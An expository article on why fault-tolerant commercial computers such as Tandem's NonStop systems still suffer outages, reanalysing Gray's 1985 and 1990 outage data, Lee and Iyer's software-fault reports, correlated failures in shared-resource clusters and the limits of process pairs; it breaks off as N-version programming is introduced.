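# Causes of outages in fault-tolerant commercial computer systems

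## How redundant computers keep running, and how their outages are counted

A fault-tolerant computer keeps working after one of its parts breaks. It has redundancy, meaning more parts than the work needs, so that a spare can take over. Companies wanted such machines for work where downtime costs money or endangers someone, such as telephone billing, running cash machines and monitoring hospital patients. Tandem Computers, a Californian firm, sold an early commercial line called NonStop from the 1970s. Today's cloud services apply the same principle across many thousands of machines.

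Fault-tolerant computers are built so that no single broken part can stop them, but they still have outages, periods in which they do not deliver their service to users. Field records going back to the 1980s offer evidence about the causes. These causes would also matter for a guardian AI, a hypothetical long-lived system that protects humanity and runs as many copies for safety. The records are hard to interpret without knowing how the machines work and how people count their failures.

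Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is the underlying cause, such as a broken disc, a programming mistake or a wrong command. An error is the incorrect internal state that results, such as a wrong account balance in memory. A failure occurs when an error makes the service delivered to users incorrect. The usual reference for these terms is *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. The terms apply at every level of a system, so the failure of a disc is a fault in the computer that contains it. Fault tolerance means stopping this sequence at some point, so that a part can fail without the whole system failing.

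Availability is the share of time in which a system delivers its service. It depends on the mean time between failures (MTBF) and the mean time to repair (MTTR), the average time needed to restore service:

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

In the 1980s a well-run conventional transaction-processing system failed about once every two weeks and stayed down for about 90 minutes, according to *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985), a study by Jim Gray of Tandem. With 336 hours of operation for every 1.5 hours of downtime, its availability was 336 / 337.5, or about 99.6%, which left some 39 hours of downtime a year. Gray added that outages usually came during peak demand.

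Recovery takes up most of the 90 minutes in Gray's timeline. The operator needs three minutes to decide to restart and five more to save the system's state for later analysis. The operating system is back by minute 12 and the database by minute 17. Reconnecting a large network of terminals then takes until minute 70, and users need another 20 minutes to resume their work.

A spare cuts downtime to almost nothing. Gray gave the example of a bank's cash machines. If one terminal in a hundred is broken at any time, a site with one terminal has 99% availability. At a site with two terminals, each with its own communications line, customers can nearly always use one of them. If the terminals break independently, both are out of order only 0.01% of the time.

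However, spares alone are not enough. The mathematician John von Neumann calculated that a machine made of unreliable parts would need 20,000-fold redundancy to run for 100 years between failures. Commercial systems of the 1980s needed only two of each part. They had better components, but Gray attributed the difference mainly to modularity. In von Neumann's model, a failure in any bundle of wires brought down the whole machine, whereas a modern module can fail without stopping the others. Each module is also fail-fast, meaning it either works correctly or stops at once.

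### Inside a NonStop system

Tandem began work on its design in December 1974. Other manufacturers had already joined several processors together, but Katzman (1977), in *The Tandem 16*, pointed out that their systems were full of single points of failure. One failed power supply in a switch, or one faulty chip in a controller, could stop the whole system. Tandem wanted a system that would keep running through any single failure and that technicians could repair while it ran.

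A NonStop system had between two and sixteen processors, each with its own memory, power supply, backup battery and channel to the discs and terminals. Two separate buses (shared lines that carry messages) connected all the processors. Each device controller had two ports, connected to different processors, and Katzman noted that the ports used physically separate chips so that no single chip could disable both. Each controller also drew current continuously from two power supplies. Tandem had first planned to use a relay to switch between supplies, but dropped it partly because a relay can itself fail in awkward ways. Customers could have the system "mirror" a disc by keeping identical data on a second one.

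The software followed the same plan. Important programs ran as process pairs, two copies on separate processors, of which the second takes over if the first stops. Bartlett (1981), in *A NonStop Kernel*, traced what happens when a program asks such a pair to write a record to disc:

1. The program sends the request, with a sequence number, to the primary copy.
2. The primary checks the number. If it has already done this job, it returns the saved result and does nothing else.
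3. If the job is new, the primary sends the request and the new data to the backup copy. Tandem called this a checkpoint.
4. The primary writes the data to disc and sends the backup a note that the job is complete. Both copies advance their sequence number.
5. The primary returns the result to the program.

Every processor sends a short "I AM ALIVE" message, as Gray called it, to all the others once a second over both buses. Every two seconds, each processor checks for these messages, treats any processor that has sent none as down, and cancels the messages outstanding with it. If the primary copy was on the failed processor, the backup becomes the primary and finishes any unfinished job from the last checkpoint. The program's request is sent again to the new primary, and the sequence number prevents a second write. After a technician replaces the broken part and reloads the processor, the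 copies that start there become the backups because their partners are already running.

All this protects against one fault at a time. Bartlett, Gray and Horst used the term "single-fault-tolerant" for it in *Fault Tolerance in Tandem Computer Systems*. Until the repair is complete, the affected part has no spare. The design also assumes limits on how far a fault can spread, for example that a fault in a processor's memory disables at most that processor. These assumptions don't cover problems from outside the machine, chiefly mistakes by operators and service staff, which Bartlett already thought were perhaps the most serious in actual operation. People often made these mistakes while responding to another fault, when one wrong step could bring down the entire system.

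### Stopping and giving wrong results

A backup can take over properly only if the faulty component stops. If a processor keeps sending messages while it computes wrong balances, the other processors detect no fault, and its backup receives the wrong data. Gray therefore distinguished availability, "doing the right thing within the specified response time", from reliability, "not doing the wrong thing". A cash machine that is out of service is unavailable but reliable in this sense, while one that debits the wrong account is unreliable even if it responds promptly.

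Fail-fast design makes a component stop instead of producing a wrong result, so that a spare can take over. It depends on checks, which can miss some errors. Katzman described a memory scheme that stores five check bits with each 16-bit word. It corrects any single wrong bit, but when two bits are wrong, it sometimes changes a third and passes the word on as good. Tandem used six check bits, which detect every double error. Bartlett thought intermittent hardware failures were far more likely than permanent ones to corrupt a database if the system did not detect them at once, because background tests tend to miss them.

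Sometimes it is better to stop even when a spare is ready. Bartlett's companion paper to Katzman's describes a processor that fails while its printer is printing a cheque. An automatic retry might print a second cheque, so the program should receive an error and leave the decision to someone else. Outage statistics count only interruptions, so they would miss duplicate payments made by a system that kept running.

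### The arithmetic of a pair

How long should a pair of modules last if each covers for the other? Let MTTF, the mean time to failure, be the average time a single module runs before it fails. Two modules fail twice as often as one, so on average the first failure comes after MTTF / 2. The pair is then in danger only until the repair is complete, and the chance that the surviving module fails in that window is about MTTR / MTTF. On average, then, MTTF / MTTR such repairs pass before one goes wrong. Multiplying the two gives:

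MTTF of the pair = MTTF² / (2 × MTTR)

In *High-Availability Computer Systems* (1991), Jim Gray and Daniel Siewiorek calculated how long a pair of redundant modules should run before both are down at once, if each fails once a year and takes four hours to repair. A year has 8,760 hours, so the pair's mean time to failure is 8,760² / (2 × 4), or about 9.6 million hours, which is nearly 1,100 years.

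The result is sensitive to repair time. In a similar example in his 1985 report, Gray assumed discs that run for 10,000 hours and a "very leisurely" repair time of 24 hours, and put the life of the pair at over 1,000 years. The formula above gives only about 240 years for those inputs. A life of 1,000 years would require discs that last about twice as long, or repairs that take under six hours. Gray did say that the discs were rated above 10,000 hours and that real repairs took less than a day.

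A much larger weakness is that the derivation assumes the modules fail independently, so that after one fails, the other is only as likely to fail as on any other day. Suppose that one module failure in a hundred also disables the partner, perhaps because both share a cooling system or because a technician unplugs the wrong unit. Two modules that each fail about once a year have about two failures a year between them, so a shared failure occurs about every 50 years, and the average life of the pair drops from nearly 1,100 years to less than 50. Faster repair hardly helps, since the two modules fail together. Gray conceded that disc failures were "not quite independent" in practice. Only field data can show how far from independent they are.

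### Who reports an outage, and under which cause

Gray studied failures that customers had reported to Tandem. After interviewing some of these customers, he estimated that about half of all failures were being reported. Almost every failure that Tandem had caused was reported, but he guessed that only 30% of those due to customers' own programs were. He also suspected that operators were less likely to report failures they had caused themselves. A vendor's records will therefore tend to overstate the vendor's share of the blame relative to the customer's.

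Other sources of outage reports have different gaps. In Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk's *Annual outage analysis 2026*, the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, rates its own sources. It rates news and social media as poor, surveys as fair to good, and confidential incident reports from sites as good to very good. The incident reports mostly concern the building and its equipment. The *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) draws on a website where users report that a service has stopped working for them, and so includes 23 failures of Twitter in the year before the company went private in October 2022. Users notice interruptions that a company might never announce, but they can rarely tell what caused them.

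Next, someone has to name a cause, and often there are several. For example, a technician makes a mistake while testing a generator, the mains supply fails a week later, and the generator does not start. Donnellan and colleagues note that such cases are usually recorded as power failures. They treat human error as a contributing factor, not a root cause, and in their 2026 survey 92% of respondents said it had contributed at least slightly to their serious outages. Gray instead had a category for administration, which covered operators, configuration and maintenance. If a system failed during maintenance, he put the failure in that category, usually on circumstantial evidence. Human error could therefore top his table and be missing from Uptime's even if people made the same number of mistakes in both periods.

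The leading cause of outages also depends on how the question is worded. In one Uptime report, data centre operators most often named power as the primary cause of their latest serious outage (45%), but networks as the most common cause of any interruption to IT services. The same report found that damage to external fibre cables was the leading cause of outages in the news.

Even with an agreed list of causes, their ranking depends on whether one measures the number of outages, the customers affected or the duration. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counted 1,006 telephone outages in 1990 and 1991. Software problems accounted for 198 of them, about a fifth, but for 37 million of the 69 million customers affected. Natural disasters caused only 45 outages, but these lasted longest, averaging almost 16 hours.

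A last trap lies in comparing years. A cause's share is its percentage of all outages, while its rate is the number of outages it produces per system per year. Take 1,000 systems, each running for a full year, with these invented figures:

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware outages | 50 | 10 |
| Operator outages | 30 | 10 |
| Software outages | 20 | 20 |
| All outages | 100 | 40 |
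| Software's share | 20% | 50% |
| Software outages per 1,000 system-years | 20 | 20 |

Software's share of outages grew from the smallest to the largest, even though software did not get any worse. The systems as a whole improved from one outage every 10 years to one every 25. The largest remaining gains are in software, which would still stop each system once every 50 years even if hardware and operators never caused another outage.

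Gray (1990), in *A census of Tandem system availability between 1985 and 1990*, used this reasoning to explain why software had come to dominate Tandem's outages: the other components had become more reliable. A cause's share can also fall because other causes have grown. Donnellan and colleagues allow that this may explain why power's share in the Uptime survey fell from 54% in 2024 to 45% in 2025. Part of the fall may also be chance, since the 2025 figure rests on 96 answers and has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

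## Tandem's outage records, 1985 to 1990

For his 1985 report, Gray classified the failures that customers had reported to Tandem over seven months. Many people had studied why conventional computers fail, but Gray knew of no such study of a commercial fault-tolerant system. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, wrote in All Things Distributed's *Back-to-Basics Weekend Reading* (2017) that Gray's report was for a very long time the only study of the reliability of computers in production use.

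The sample covered more than 2,000 NonStop systems, which together ran for over 1,300 system-years. Customers reported 166 failures, including a fire and a flood. Dividing 1,300 by 166 gives an MTBF of 7.8 years. A retyped copy of Gray's report misprints this figure as 1.8 years, but gives it as 7.8 twice elsewhere in the same passage. If customers reported only half of their failures, as Gray estimated, the true MTBF was just under four years. Four large customers who kept careful records had an average MTBF of four years. This is consistent with Gray's 50% estimate, although that estimate may have come from interviews with the same customers.

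The figure of 7.8 years pools many short observations, and no single system was watched for that long. At most about one system in 13 failed in seven months. The design was only about ten years old, so the sample contained no very old systems. The longer intervals that Gray calculated for single causes, such as 73 years for hardware, therefore reflect failure rates among fairly young machines and do not show that a machine would last for decades.

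### The causes of 107 outages

About a third of the failures came from what Gray called infant mortality, meaning that a new hardware or software product had a recurring problem. He set these aside, along with failures of discs that had no duplicate. That left 107 outages:

| Cause | Share | Breakdown | MTBF for this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administration | 42% | Maintenance 25%, operations 9%, configuration 8% | 31 years |
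| Software | 25% | Tandem's software 21%, customers' applications 4% | 50 years |
| Hardware | 18% | Discs 7%, communications controllers 6%, tape 2%, power supplies 2%, central components 1% | 73 years |
| Environment | 14% | Power 9%, communications 3%, facilities 2% | 87 years |
| Unknown | 3% | | |
| All causes | 103% as printed | | 11 years |

The sample has 107 outages, so each percentage point is about one outage. The 3% for communications, for instance, is three occasions when a site lost all its lines to the local telephone exchange, and the 2% for facilities is one fire and one flood.

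Maintenance was the largest single item. Technicians could add equipment, install software and do preventive work while a NonStop system was running, and this nearly always went well. Gray estimated that maintenance brought down a given system once every 52 years. Sometimes a technician had clearly typed the wrong command or unplugged the wrong module, stopping a second part while the first was already out of action. Configuration meant assembling versions of the software, hardware and microcode (the low-level instructions inside the hardware) that worked together.

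The table omits most power cuts. Mains power in North American cities failed about every two months, but a NonStop system could keep its data and the state of its connections for more than four hours without power and then resume almost at once, so customers seldom told Tandem about short power cuts. Nobody reported an outage due to cooling.

### What the spares absorbed

Gray calculated from the known failure rates of the devices that the systems in the sample had experienced about 50,000 hardware faults, or about 38 per system per year. He concluded that fewer than one in a thousand of these faults had led to a double failure or an interruption of service.

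Probably fewer than one in a thousand hardware faults caused an outage. Hardware caused 18% of the 107 reported outages, or about 19. Gray believed that customers had reported 75% of their hardware outages, which would put the true number at about 26, or one for every 1,900 of the estimated 50,000 faults. The rate would reach one in a thousand only if the actual number of faults were little more than half that estimate.

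The 59 failures that Gray excluded matter more. They included 12 in which a new product caused a duplicated pair of discs to fail, and other new hardware may have stopped systems too. Even if all 59 were hardware failures, only about one fault in 500 would have stopped a system. That is an upper limit, since some of the 59 were software failures and others involved discs that had no spare.

The sample included over 20,000 discs, which had run for a total of more than 100 million hours. Customers reported 19 failures of duplicated discs, or seven if new products are excluded. Gray estimated the mean time between failures of a pair and its controllers at more than 5 million hours, or nearly 600 years, which he considered close to the 1,000 years he had predicted.

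However, he seems to have divided the hours of single discs by the failures of pairs. Two discs make one pair, so the sample contained at most about 50 million pair-hours. By that count, a pair failed about once every 300 years, or once every 800 years excluding the new products. Both figures are below the prediction but far above the rated MTBF of a single disc, which was a little over a year.

### How firm the ranking of causes is

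Chance alone makes the ranking uncertain. If the outages were independent, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way for administration, eight for software and seven for hardware. Administration's lead over software is probably real, but software and hardware could easily have changed places in another seven-month period. The count is also slightly inconsistent, because Gray wrote that administrators had reported 41 critical mistakes, which would be 38% of 107 outages instead of 42%.

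Leaving out new products had a larger effect. Gray did this because one bad product can cause many similar outages and distort the count. But the exclusion removed almost only hardware and software failures. If all 59 excluded failures belonged to those two causes, including them would lower administration's share from 42% to about 27% and raise the combined share of hardware and software from 43% to about 63%. Administration would then be the leading cause only when new products were excluded.

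Under-reporting pulls the other way. Gray corrected only for the missing reports about customers' own programs, which raised applications from 4% to 12% of the total and software as a whole to 30%. If one applies all of his guesses about reporting at once, including the 50% for all outages together, the result is different:

| Cause | Share as reported | Portion that reached Tandem | Share after correction |
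|---|---|---|---|
| Tandem's software | 21% | Almost all | About 10% |
| Customers' applications | 4% | 30% | About 7% |
| Hardware | 18% | 75% | About 12% |
| Administration, environment and unknown | 59% | About 40%, by subtraction | About 71% |

Software's share now falls to about a sixth. Administration, the machine's environment and unknown causes account for about 70% of outages, but the data don't show how to divide that share among them. These figures are only as reliable as the guesses used to produce them, though their direction is what one would expect from a vendor's records.

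Maintenance raises a different difficulty because Gray usually inferred its role from the fact that the system failed while technicians were working on it. That timing is fair evidence that the work triggered the outage. If technicians worked on a system 1% of the time, only about one of the 80 or so outages with other causes would have coincided with their work by chance.

An outage that began during maintenance was not necessarily caused by a technician's mistake. Bringing a repaired processor back into service uses parts of the software that seldom run, and a defect there would leave the same trace in the records as a wrong command. So some of the 41 "critical mistakes" were probably software faults that maintenance exposed.

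Hardware failures also contribute indirectly to maintenance outages. Many repairs begin with a broken component, and during any repair someone may unplug the wrong one. More reliable hardware should therefore reduce maintenance outages as well.

### The comparison with conventional machines

Citing a study by Mourad, Gray wrote that the proportions among the causes of outages were "about the same" on conventional mainframes. Administration and software already dominated on those machines, which lacked Tandem's spares, so Gray did not attribute their place at the top of his table to redundancy. In his account, Tandem's systems differed in the overall rate, with hardware, software and operations each failing more than 500 times less often.

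If Gray was right, Tandem's design did far more than survive broken parts. That is plausible, because an operator who stopped the wrong processor usually did no harm, since another took over, and process pairs let programs survive many software faults. Gray was amazed that people made a critical mistake only once every few decades, and he credited this partly to the design and partly to the administrators, who he thought were very careful. Companies that pay extra for a fault-tolerant computer may well train its operators better too, which would reduce mistakes regardless of the redundancy.

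Other evidence contradicts the claim about proportions. INPUT (1989), a market research firm, surveyed users of large computer systems in the United States. The systems averaged 0.9 interruptions a month. Hardware caused 63% of them, system software 16%, application software 5% and other causes 16%. Even if every "other" interruption was an operator's mistake, people and software together caused only 37%.

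By INPUT's figures, a conventional system had a hardware interruption about every 54 days and a software interruption about every five months. Gray's mean times between failures for Tandem were 73 years for hardware and 50 years for software. Hardware interruptions were therefore about 500 times rarer on Tandem's machines, and software interruptions about 110 times rarer. These figures suggest that redundancy changed the ranking of causes by reducing hardware interruptions the most.

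The comparison is rough because it sets a survey of users against failures reported to a vendor. Gray's intervals also leave out immature products, which INPUT's users presumably had to use. INPUT's list had no separate entry for operators, so some users may have blamed the hardware for their own mistakes.

Gray's factor of 500 is also shaky. It fits an 11-year MTBF for Tandem against one week for conventional machines, but elsewhere in the report he gave conventional systems two weeks. Counting all 166 failures lowers Tandem's MTBF to 7.8 years, which is about 200 times as long as two weeks. Sanders's lecture slides, *Dependability* (2006), put conventional machines at 6 to 12 weeks between failures, citing surveys of 1,383 organisations in Japan and 450 companies in the United States. Tandem's 7.8 years is about 35 to 70 times as long as that, which is still a very large improvement. Whether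 the improvement also changed the ranking of the causes of outages depends on which account of conventional machines one believes.

### Fewer people, and fewer changes

Gray's first recommendation was to build systems that configured themselves and needed as little maintenance and operator interaction as possible. He wanted any remaining requests for operator input to be simple and consistent, and wrong answers to do no harm. He gave the example of Tandem's newest discs, which had no scheduled maintenance and which technicians could install without special training. He expected hardware to keep improving through better design and fewer connectors, but was less hopeful about software and administration because systems were becoming more complex.

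Jim Gray had more trouble deciding when customers should change a working system. He wrote that new products had caused a third of all failures and maintenance a third of the rest, though his table gives 25% for maintenance alone and 33% for maintenance and configuration combined. These figures suggested that customers should install proven products and then leave them alone.

By contrast, another Tandem study found that a high percentage of outages came from known bugs for which Tandem had a fix that the customer had not yet installed. Gray summed up the contradiction as "never change it and change it ASAP!"

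Most customers waited until the next major release to install fixes, relying on fault tolerance to protect them in the meantime. Gray thought this was wrong for hardware, where skipping preventive maintenance might look good at first but was disastrous in the long term. He advised customers to install hardware fixes promptly and to schedule the work for a time when a mistake would do little damage.

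The Tandem study's recommendations for software differed from those for hardware, partly because software fixes outnumbered hardware fixes by several orders of magnitude. The study recommended installing a software fix immediately only if the bug was causing outages. Otherwise, the customer should wait for a major release and test it carefully in its own environment before installing it.

Gray guessed that one bug per thousand lines remained in Tandem's 4 million lines of code, or about 4,000 bugs. A system had a software outage about once in 50 years. The average bug would therefore stop a given system once in 200,000 years, and would have a one in 20,000 chance of doing so within ten years.

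Installing a fix can itself cause an outage. Maintenance caused one outage per 52 system-years. If technicians worked on each system ten times a year (a figure assumed for illustration), about one visit in 500 caused an outage. At that rate, a special visit to fix one average bug would be about 40 times as likely to cause an outage as leaving the bug alone for a decade.

Installing many fixes together changes the balance. A release that removed 100 average bugs would have about a one-in-200 chance of preventing an outage over ten years, for the same one-in-500 risk of a single visit. New bugs in the release could still cancel this advantage, so the testing matters.

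Gray cited work by Adams, who had found that most bugs were very unlikely to be encountered again by anyone. A few bugs must then cause most of the repeated outages, and those are the ones worth fixing at once.

The rule has a drawback, since someone must suffer an outage before anyone knows that a bug is serious. The Tandem study also doesn't settle how long customers should wait. Gray gave no figure for its "high percentage". The study counted outages that a prompt fix would have prevented, but a fair comparison would also need the outages that prompt installation would have caused.

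### The 1990 census

By the end of the decade, the order of the causes had changed. In his 1990 census of outages reported to Tandem, Gray attributed 62% to software and 15% to system operations, the second-largest cause. He called this "a dramatic shift" from 1985. Hardware and its maintenance had clearly become more reliable, and he concluded that neither was still a major source of outages, even after allowing for under-reporting.

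Much of the apparent rise in software's share of outages, from 25% in the first study to 62%, comes from comparing unlike figures. Nørvåg (1999), in *An Introduction to Fault-Tolerant Systems*, took Tandem's shares for 1985 and 1989 from a textbook by Gray and Andreas Reuter. In those figures, software's share rose from 43% to over 60%, while hardware's fell from 30% to 10%. Both 1985 shares are well above those in Gray's first table, which gives 25% for software and 18% for hardware.

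The excluded products probably explain most of the gap. If software caused 43% of all 166 reported failures and hardware caused 30%, they would account for about 71 and 50 failures, or 121 together. Gray's table of 107 outages contains only about 46 from those two causes. Adding all 59 excluded failures would give 105, still 16 short of 121.

Different categories may explain the rest of the difference. Gray's first table grouped hardware and software maintenance under administration. In the scheme Nørvåg described, maintenance covers only hardware work such as upgrades, and installing new software counts as operations. Someone who re-sorted the 1985 reports could also have moved doubtful maintenance cases to hardware or software. The textbook's 1985 figures may also cover a different set of reports from the first study.

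Did software get worse, then? A larger share can't settle that, because the total number of outages also changed. Sanders's slides put the MTBF of Tandem systems in the 1990 census at 21 years. Dividing the MTBF by a cause's share gives the average time between outages from that cause:

| | MTBF, all causes | Software outages, per system | Hardware outages, per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985, without immature products | 11 years | One in 50 years | One in 73 years |
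| 1985, all reported failures, with the textbook's shares | 7.8 years | One in 18 years | One in 26 years |
| 1989 | 21 years | One in 34 years | One in 210 years |

The second row is the fairer comparison with the 1989 figures, provided that the textbook's shares describe the same kind of report as the 166 failures. By that measure, software improved more slowly than everything around it. Software outages became almost half as frequent per system, while hardware outages became eight times rarer. Against the first row, software seems to have become worse, with an outage every 34 years instead of every 50, but that row leaves out the failures of new products, and nothing suggests that the 1989 figures do.

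The improvement is more impressive given the growth of Tandem's code, which Gray reported in 1985 to be about 20% a year. At that rate the code would have doubled by 1989, so outages per line must have fallen by considerably more than half.

These figures all depend on what customers chose to report. If customers had become less likely to report failures to Tandem by 1989, the measured MTBF would have risen even if the machines had not improved. But a uniform drop in reporting would not have changed each cause's share of outages, so it could not explain why hardware's share fell so far below software's.

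It is less clear whether operator outages became rarer. Operators caused 15% of the outages in the census, or one per system every 140 years. In the first study, operations alone caused about ten outages in 1,300 system-years, or one every 135 years, which is practically the same rate. But if the census counted configuration under operations, as Nørvåg's scheme does, the comparable 1985 figure is one about every 70 years, and the rate of operator outages would have halved.

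Operators' reluctance to report their own mistakes probably makes the 15% too low. If Tandem heard of every software outage but only one operator outage in three, software's share would fall to about 48% and the operators' share would rise to about 35%. Operators would overtake software only if Tandem heard of fewer than one in four of their outages. That is a lower rate than any Gray guessed at in 1985, though not far below his 30% for customers' applications. Operators did come first in some later records that did not depend on reports to a vendor, including those of two of the three services studied in *Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?*

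## How often copies fail together

A Tandem system went decades between software outages, even though its code probably contained thousands of bugs. Gray credited much of this to process pairs, which is puzzling because both copies in a pair run the same program. A broken chip affects only one processor, but one would expect a bug that stops the primary to stop the backup too.

### Why a retry often works

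Gray argued that most bugs left in mature software are transient. A repeatable bug reappears whenever someone runs the same operation, so testers or early customers usually find it. The bugs that remain tend to appear only in unusual circumstances, such as when a memory buffer is full or two programs change the same data at the same moment. Those circumstances have usually passed by the time a backup retries the operation. Gray called transient bugs Heisenbugs, after Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, because they often vanish when a programmer looks for them. He called repeatable bugs Bohrbugs because they are solid, like Bohr's model of the atom.

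Lee and Iyer (1995), in *Software Dependability in the Tandem GUARDIAN System*, traced a transient fault in Tandem's operating system. A program requested a memory buffer at a busy moment when none was free. A bug made the system report success anyway, so the program used an invalid address and its processor halted. The backup probably repeated the request successfully because its own processor had a free buffer.

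A backup running the same software as the primary avoids a programming mistake only if it runs under different conditions. In a lockstep design, two processors execute the same instructions at the same time. If one breaks, the other continues without a pause, but a programming mistake makes both fail in the same way because they are in the same state. Similarly, on the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the same arithmetic error shut down both the active and the backup navigation units. *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016) cites that flight as an example of how copying software also copies its dormant faults.

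Checkpoints let the backup differ more from the primary, because the backup has its own memory and timing. Tandem's early checkpoints copied changes in the primary's internal state. Later ones described the update itself, which Gray noted made a bug in the primary less likely to corrupt the backup.

In the simplest kind of process pair, the backup has no record of the interrupted work. The system cancels each unfinished transaction (a group of changes that must take effect together or not at all) and restarts it from the original request. As a result, if the primary has corrupted its own memory, very little of the corruption reaches the backup.

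### Measuring the survival rate

If backups survive a share *s* of the software faults that stop a primary, the average time between software outages is multiplied by 1 / (1 − *s*). That time becomes four times as long if backups survive 75% of these faults, and 100 times as long if they survive 99%.

Gray tried to measure how often copies fail together, using error logs from several dozen systems. He studied the spooler, the program that queues documents for printing. When one of its processes detected a fault, it stopped and its partner retried the work. If the partner also failed, Gray counted the fault as repeatable. He found one repeatable fault in 132. With a sample this small, the true share could be as high as about 4%, and other programs may differ from the spooler.

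Gray also cited Mourad's figures for MVS, an IBM operating system that ran special recovery routines after a fault. About 90% of faults in the system software had such a routine, and the routines kept the system running in 76% of those cases. Gray wrote that they extended the software's MTBF by a factor of four. That is correct for faults that had a routine, but across all system software faults the survival rate was about 68% and the improvement about threefold. In *Software fault tolerance in computer operating systems*, Iyer and Lee (1994) found that recovery routines almost doubled the fault tolerance of MVS, but that the system still had almost a 50% chance of failing when a critical job was involved.

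### Two hundred reports from 1991

Lee and Iyer had more detailed evidence about Tandem, from 200 reports in 1991 of processors that had halted, apparently because of operating system faults. Tandem's analysts had confirmed a software fault in 153 cases by locating it, reproducing the failure and testing a fix. They suspected software in another 26 cases. The other 21 were mostly hardware or operational problems.

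The 153 confirmed failures came from 100 distinct faults, and 110 of them (72%) were recurrences of faults Tandem already knew about. Some occurred while programmers were still working on a fix, and others occurred because a fix had not worked. Lee and Iyer thought the main reason was probably that customers who had not yet encountered a bug did not install the fix, fearing it would cause new ones.

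Copies of a program at different companies can fail from the same fault at different times. The delay gives the vendor time to warn customers whose copies have not yet failed. In Lee and Iyer's model, eliminating repeat failures from the same fault would have tripled the average time between software outages.

How often did the backup take over successfully? Of 169 failures with a clear outcome, 138 (82%) halted only one processor. But the backup had not always met the same bug and survived it. Lee and Iyer classified the 138 cases as follows:

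| Why only one processor halted | Share |
|---|---|
| The backup repeated the task and did not trigger the fault | 29% |
| The backup did not have to repeat the task | 20% |
| Analysts had not identified the cause | 19% |
| The fault stopped a processor running a backup | 16% |
| Lee and Iyer could not classify the case | 12% |
| The error surfaced after the task had finished | About 4%, by subtraction |

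In one case where the backup did not have to repeat the task, an operator ran a monitoring tool with a rarely used option. The tool corrupted the processor's memory and halted it. The tool had no backup, since there was no point in monitoring a halted processor. The other programs continued on other processors. Lee and Iyer regarded such cases as a side benefit of process pairs. Leaving them out lowers the survival rate to 110 of 141, or 78%.

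They then removed 22 failures of backup processes, because the complexity added by process pairs had led to these faults. That left 88 survivals out of 119, or 74%, which they rounded to 75%.

A stricter test is to count only cases where the backup clearly faced the fault again or repeated the failed task. The backup succeeded in 40 of these and halted from the same fault in 17, a survival rate of 70%, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. That is far below the survival rate in Gray's spooler test, which was 131 out of 132.

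Differences in how faults were reported may explain much of the gap. The spooler logged its own faults, whereas Lee and Iyer relied on people to report failures. Experienced Tandem engineers believed that about 80% of software failures went unreported, and that most of these involved only one processor. If they were right, Lee and Iyer's original 82% could be as high as 96%. At that rate, process pairs would make software outages about 25 times rarer, compared with about four times rarer at 74%.

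### When both copies stopped

More than one processor halted in 31 of the failures. Lee and Iyer could explain 28 of these, and in 24 of those 28 the failed primary's backup could not continue. Of these 24, the same fault stopped both copies in 17, the backup's processor hit another fault during the takeover in four, and the other three were unclear.

Only one of the 28 was a coincidence of two independent faults. Fast repair protects a pair of discs against such coincidences, but in Lee and Iyer's model of Tandem's software, faster recovery had almost no effect on the average time between outages.

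About half of the multiple halts forced a restart of the whole system. Usually the first two processors to halt controlled the same set of discs, which then became inaccessible, so other processors that needed files on them halted too. Lee and Iyer counted 18 failures of the whole system, including a few that began with a single halt. They thought that keeping other process pairs off the two processors that controlled the same discs could have prevented up to 12 of these failures.

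A third copy might not have helped, since a fault that stops two identical copies may stop three. Gray saw little value in process triples because operators and other parts of the system failed far more often than a pair did. He thought a replica at a remote site, with different hardware, administrators and surroundings, was more useful. It would run the same software but still protect against most transient faults.

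### Machines that share resources

Tandem kept its processors largely separate, whereas Digital Equipment Corporation's VAXcluster joined ordinary computers that shared resources such as discs. In *Failure analysis and modeling of a VAXcluster system*, Tang, Iyer and Subramani (1990) found that about 40% of failures in such a cluster came in bursts and involved several machines. Errors in shared resources caused more than 46% of all failures. The cluster recovered from over 99% of these errors, so they must have been very common.

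Tang and Iyer (1992), in *Analysis and modeling of correlated failures in multicomputer systems*, found that most correlated failures in two VAXclusters were related to shared resources and spread from one machine to another.

Spare machines still helped a great deal. Tang and colleagues calculated that the expected level of service would fall to half in 18 hours if the work needed all seven machines, but in 80 days if any three were enough. The 40% figure does not apply to Tandem, whose design avoided much of this sharing, but it shows how far from independent failures can be when computers share equipment.

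### Bugs that return on every retry

Process pairs look much less useful for ordinary applications. Consider 139 serious bugs that users reported in three open-source programs of the 1990s: the Apache web server, the GNOME desktop and the MySQL database. The bug reports and source code suggest how each would behave on a retry:

| Kind of fault | Apache | GNOME | MySQL | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
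| Repeatable with the same requests | 36 | 39 | 38 | 113 (81%) |
| Dependent on a condition likely to persist, such as a full disc | 7 | 3 | 4 | 14 (10%) |
| Transient | 7 | 3 | 2 | 12 (9%) |

One version of Apache crashed whenever someone submitted a very long web address, and one version of MySQL crashed when a user asked it to count the entries in an empty table. A backup running the same version would crash on the same request. If 9% of failures were transient, process pairs would reduce outages by only about 9%.

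However, these figures are counts of bugs, whereas Gray counted failures, as did Lee and Iyer. A bug that crashes a program every day counts the same as one that crashes it once a year. Users may also be less likely to report a crash they cannot reproduce. Even in Tandem's operating system, only 14 of Lee and Iyer's 100 distinct faults were timing problems.

The table also assumes that recovery restores the program's entire state, so if a program has reached its limit on open files, the backup would too. Gray's simplest process pairs discard most of this state and might survive some such faults. But even if they survived every fault in the table's second row, the total survived would rise only to 26 of 139, or 19%.

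The rest of the difference probably reflects how mature the software was. Gray's hypothesis was about programs that had been carefully tested and used for months or years. Developers of the open-source programs added features quickly, and new code brings new repeatable bugs. Tandem's high survival rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a pair would survive bugs in a recently changed program.

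### Programs written by different people

N-version programming is meant to keep copies of a program from sharing the same mistakes. Several teams write the program separately from the same specification, the versions run in parallel, and the system takes the majority answer. Chen and Avižienis proposed this in the 1970s. Avižienis conjectured that if the teams worked independently, two versions would be unlikely to have similar errors at the same point.

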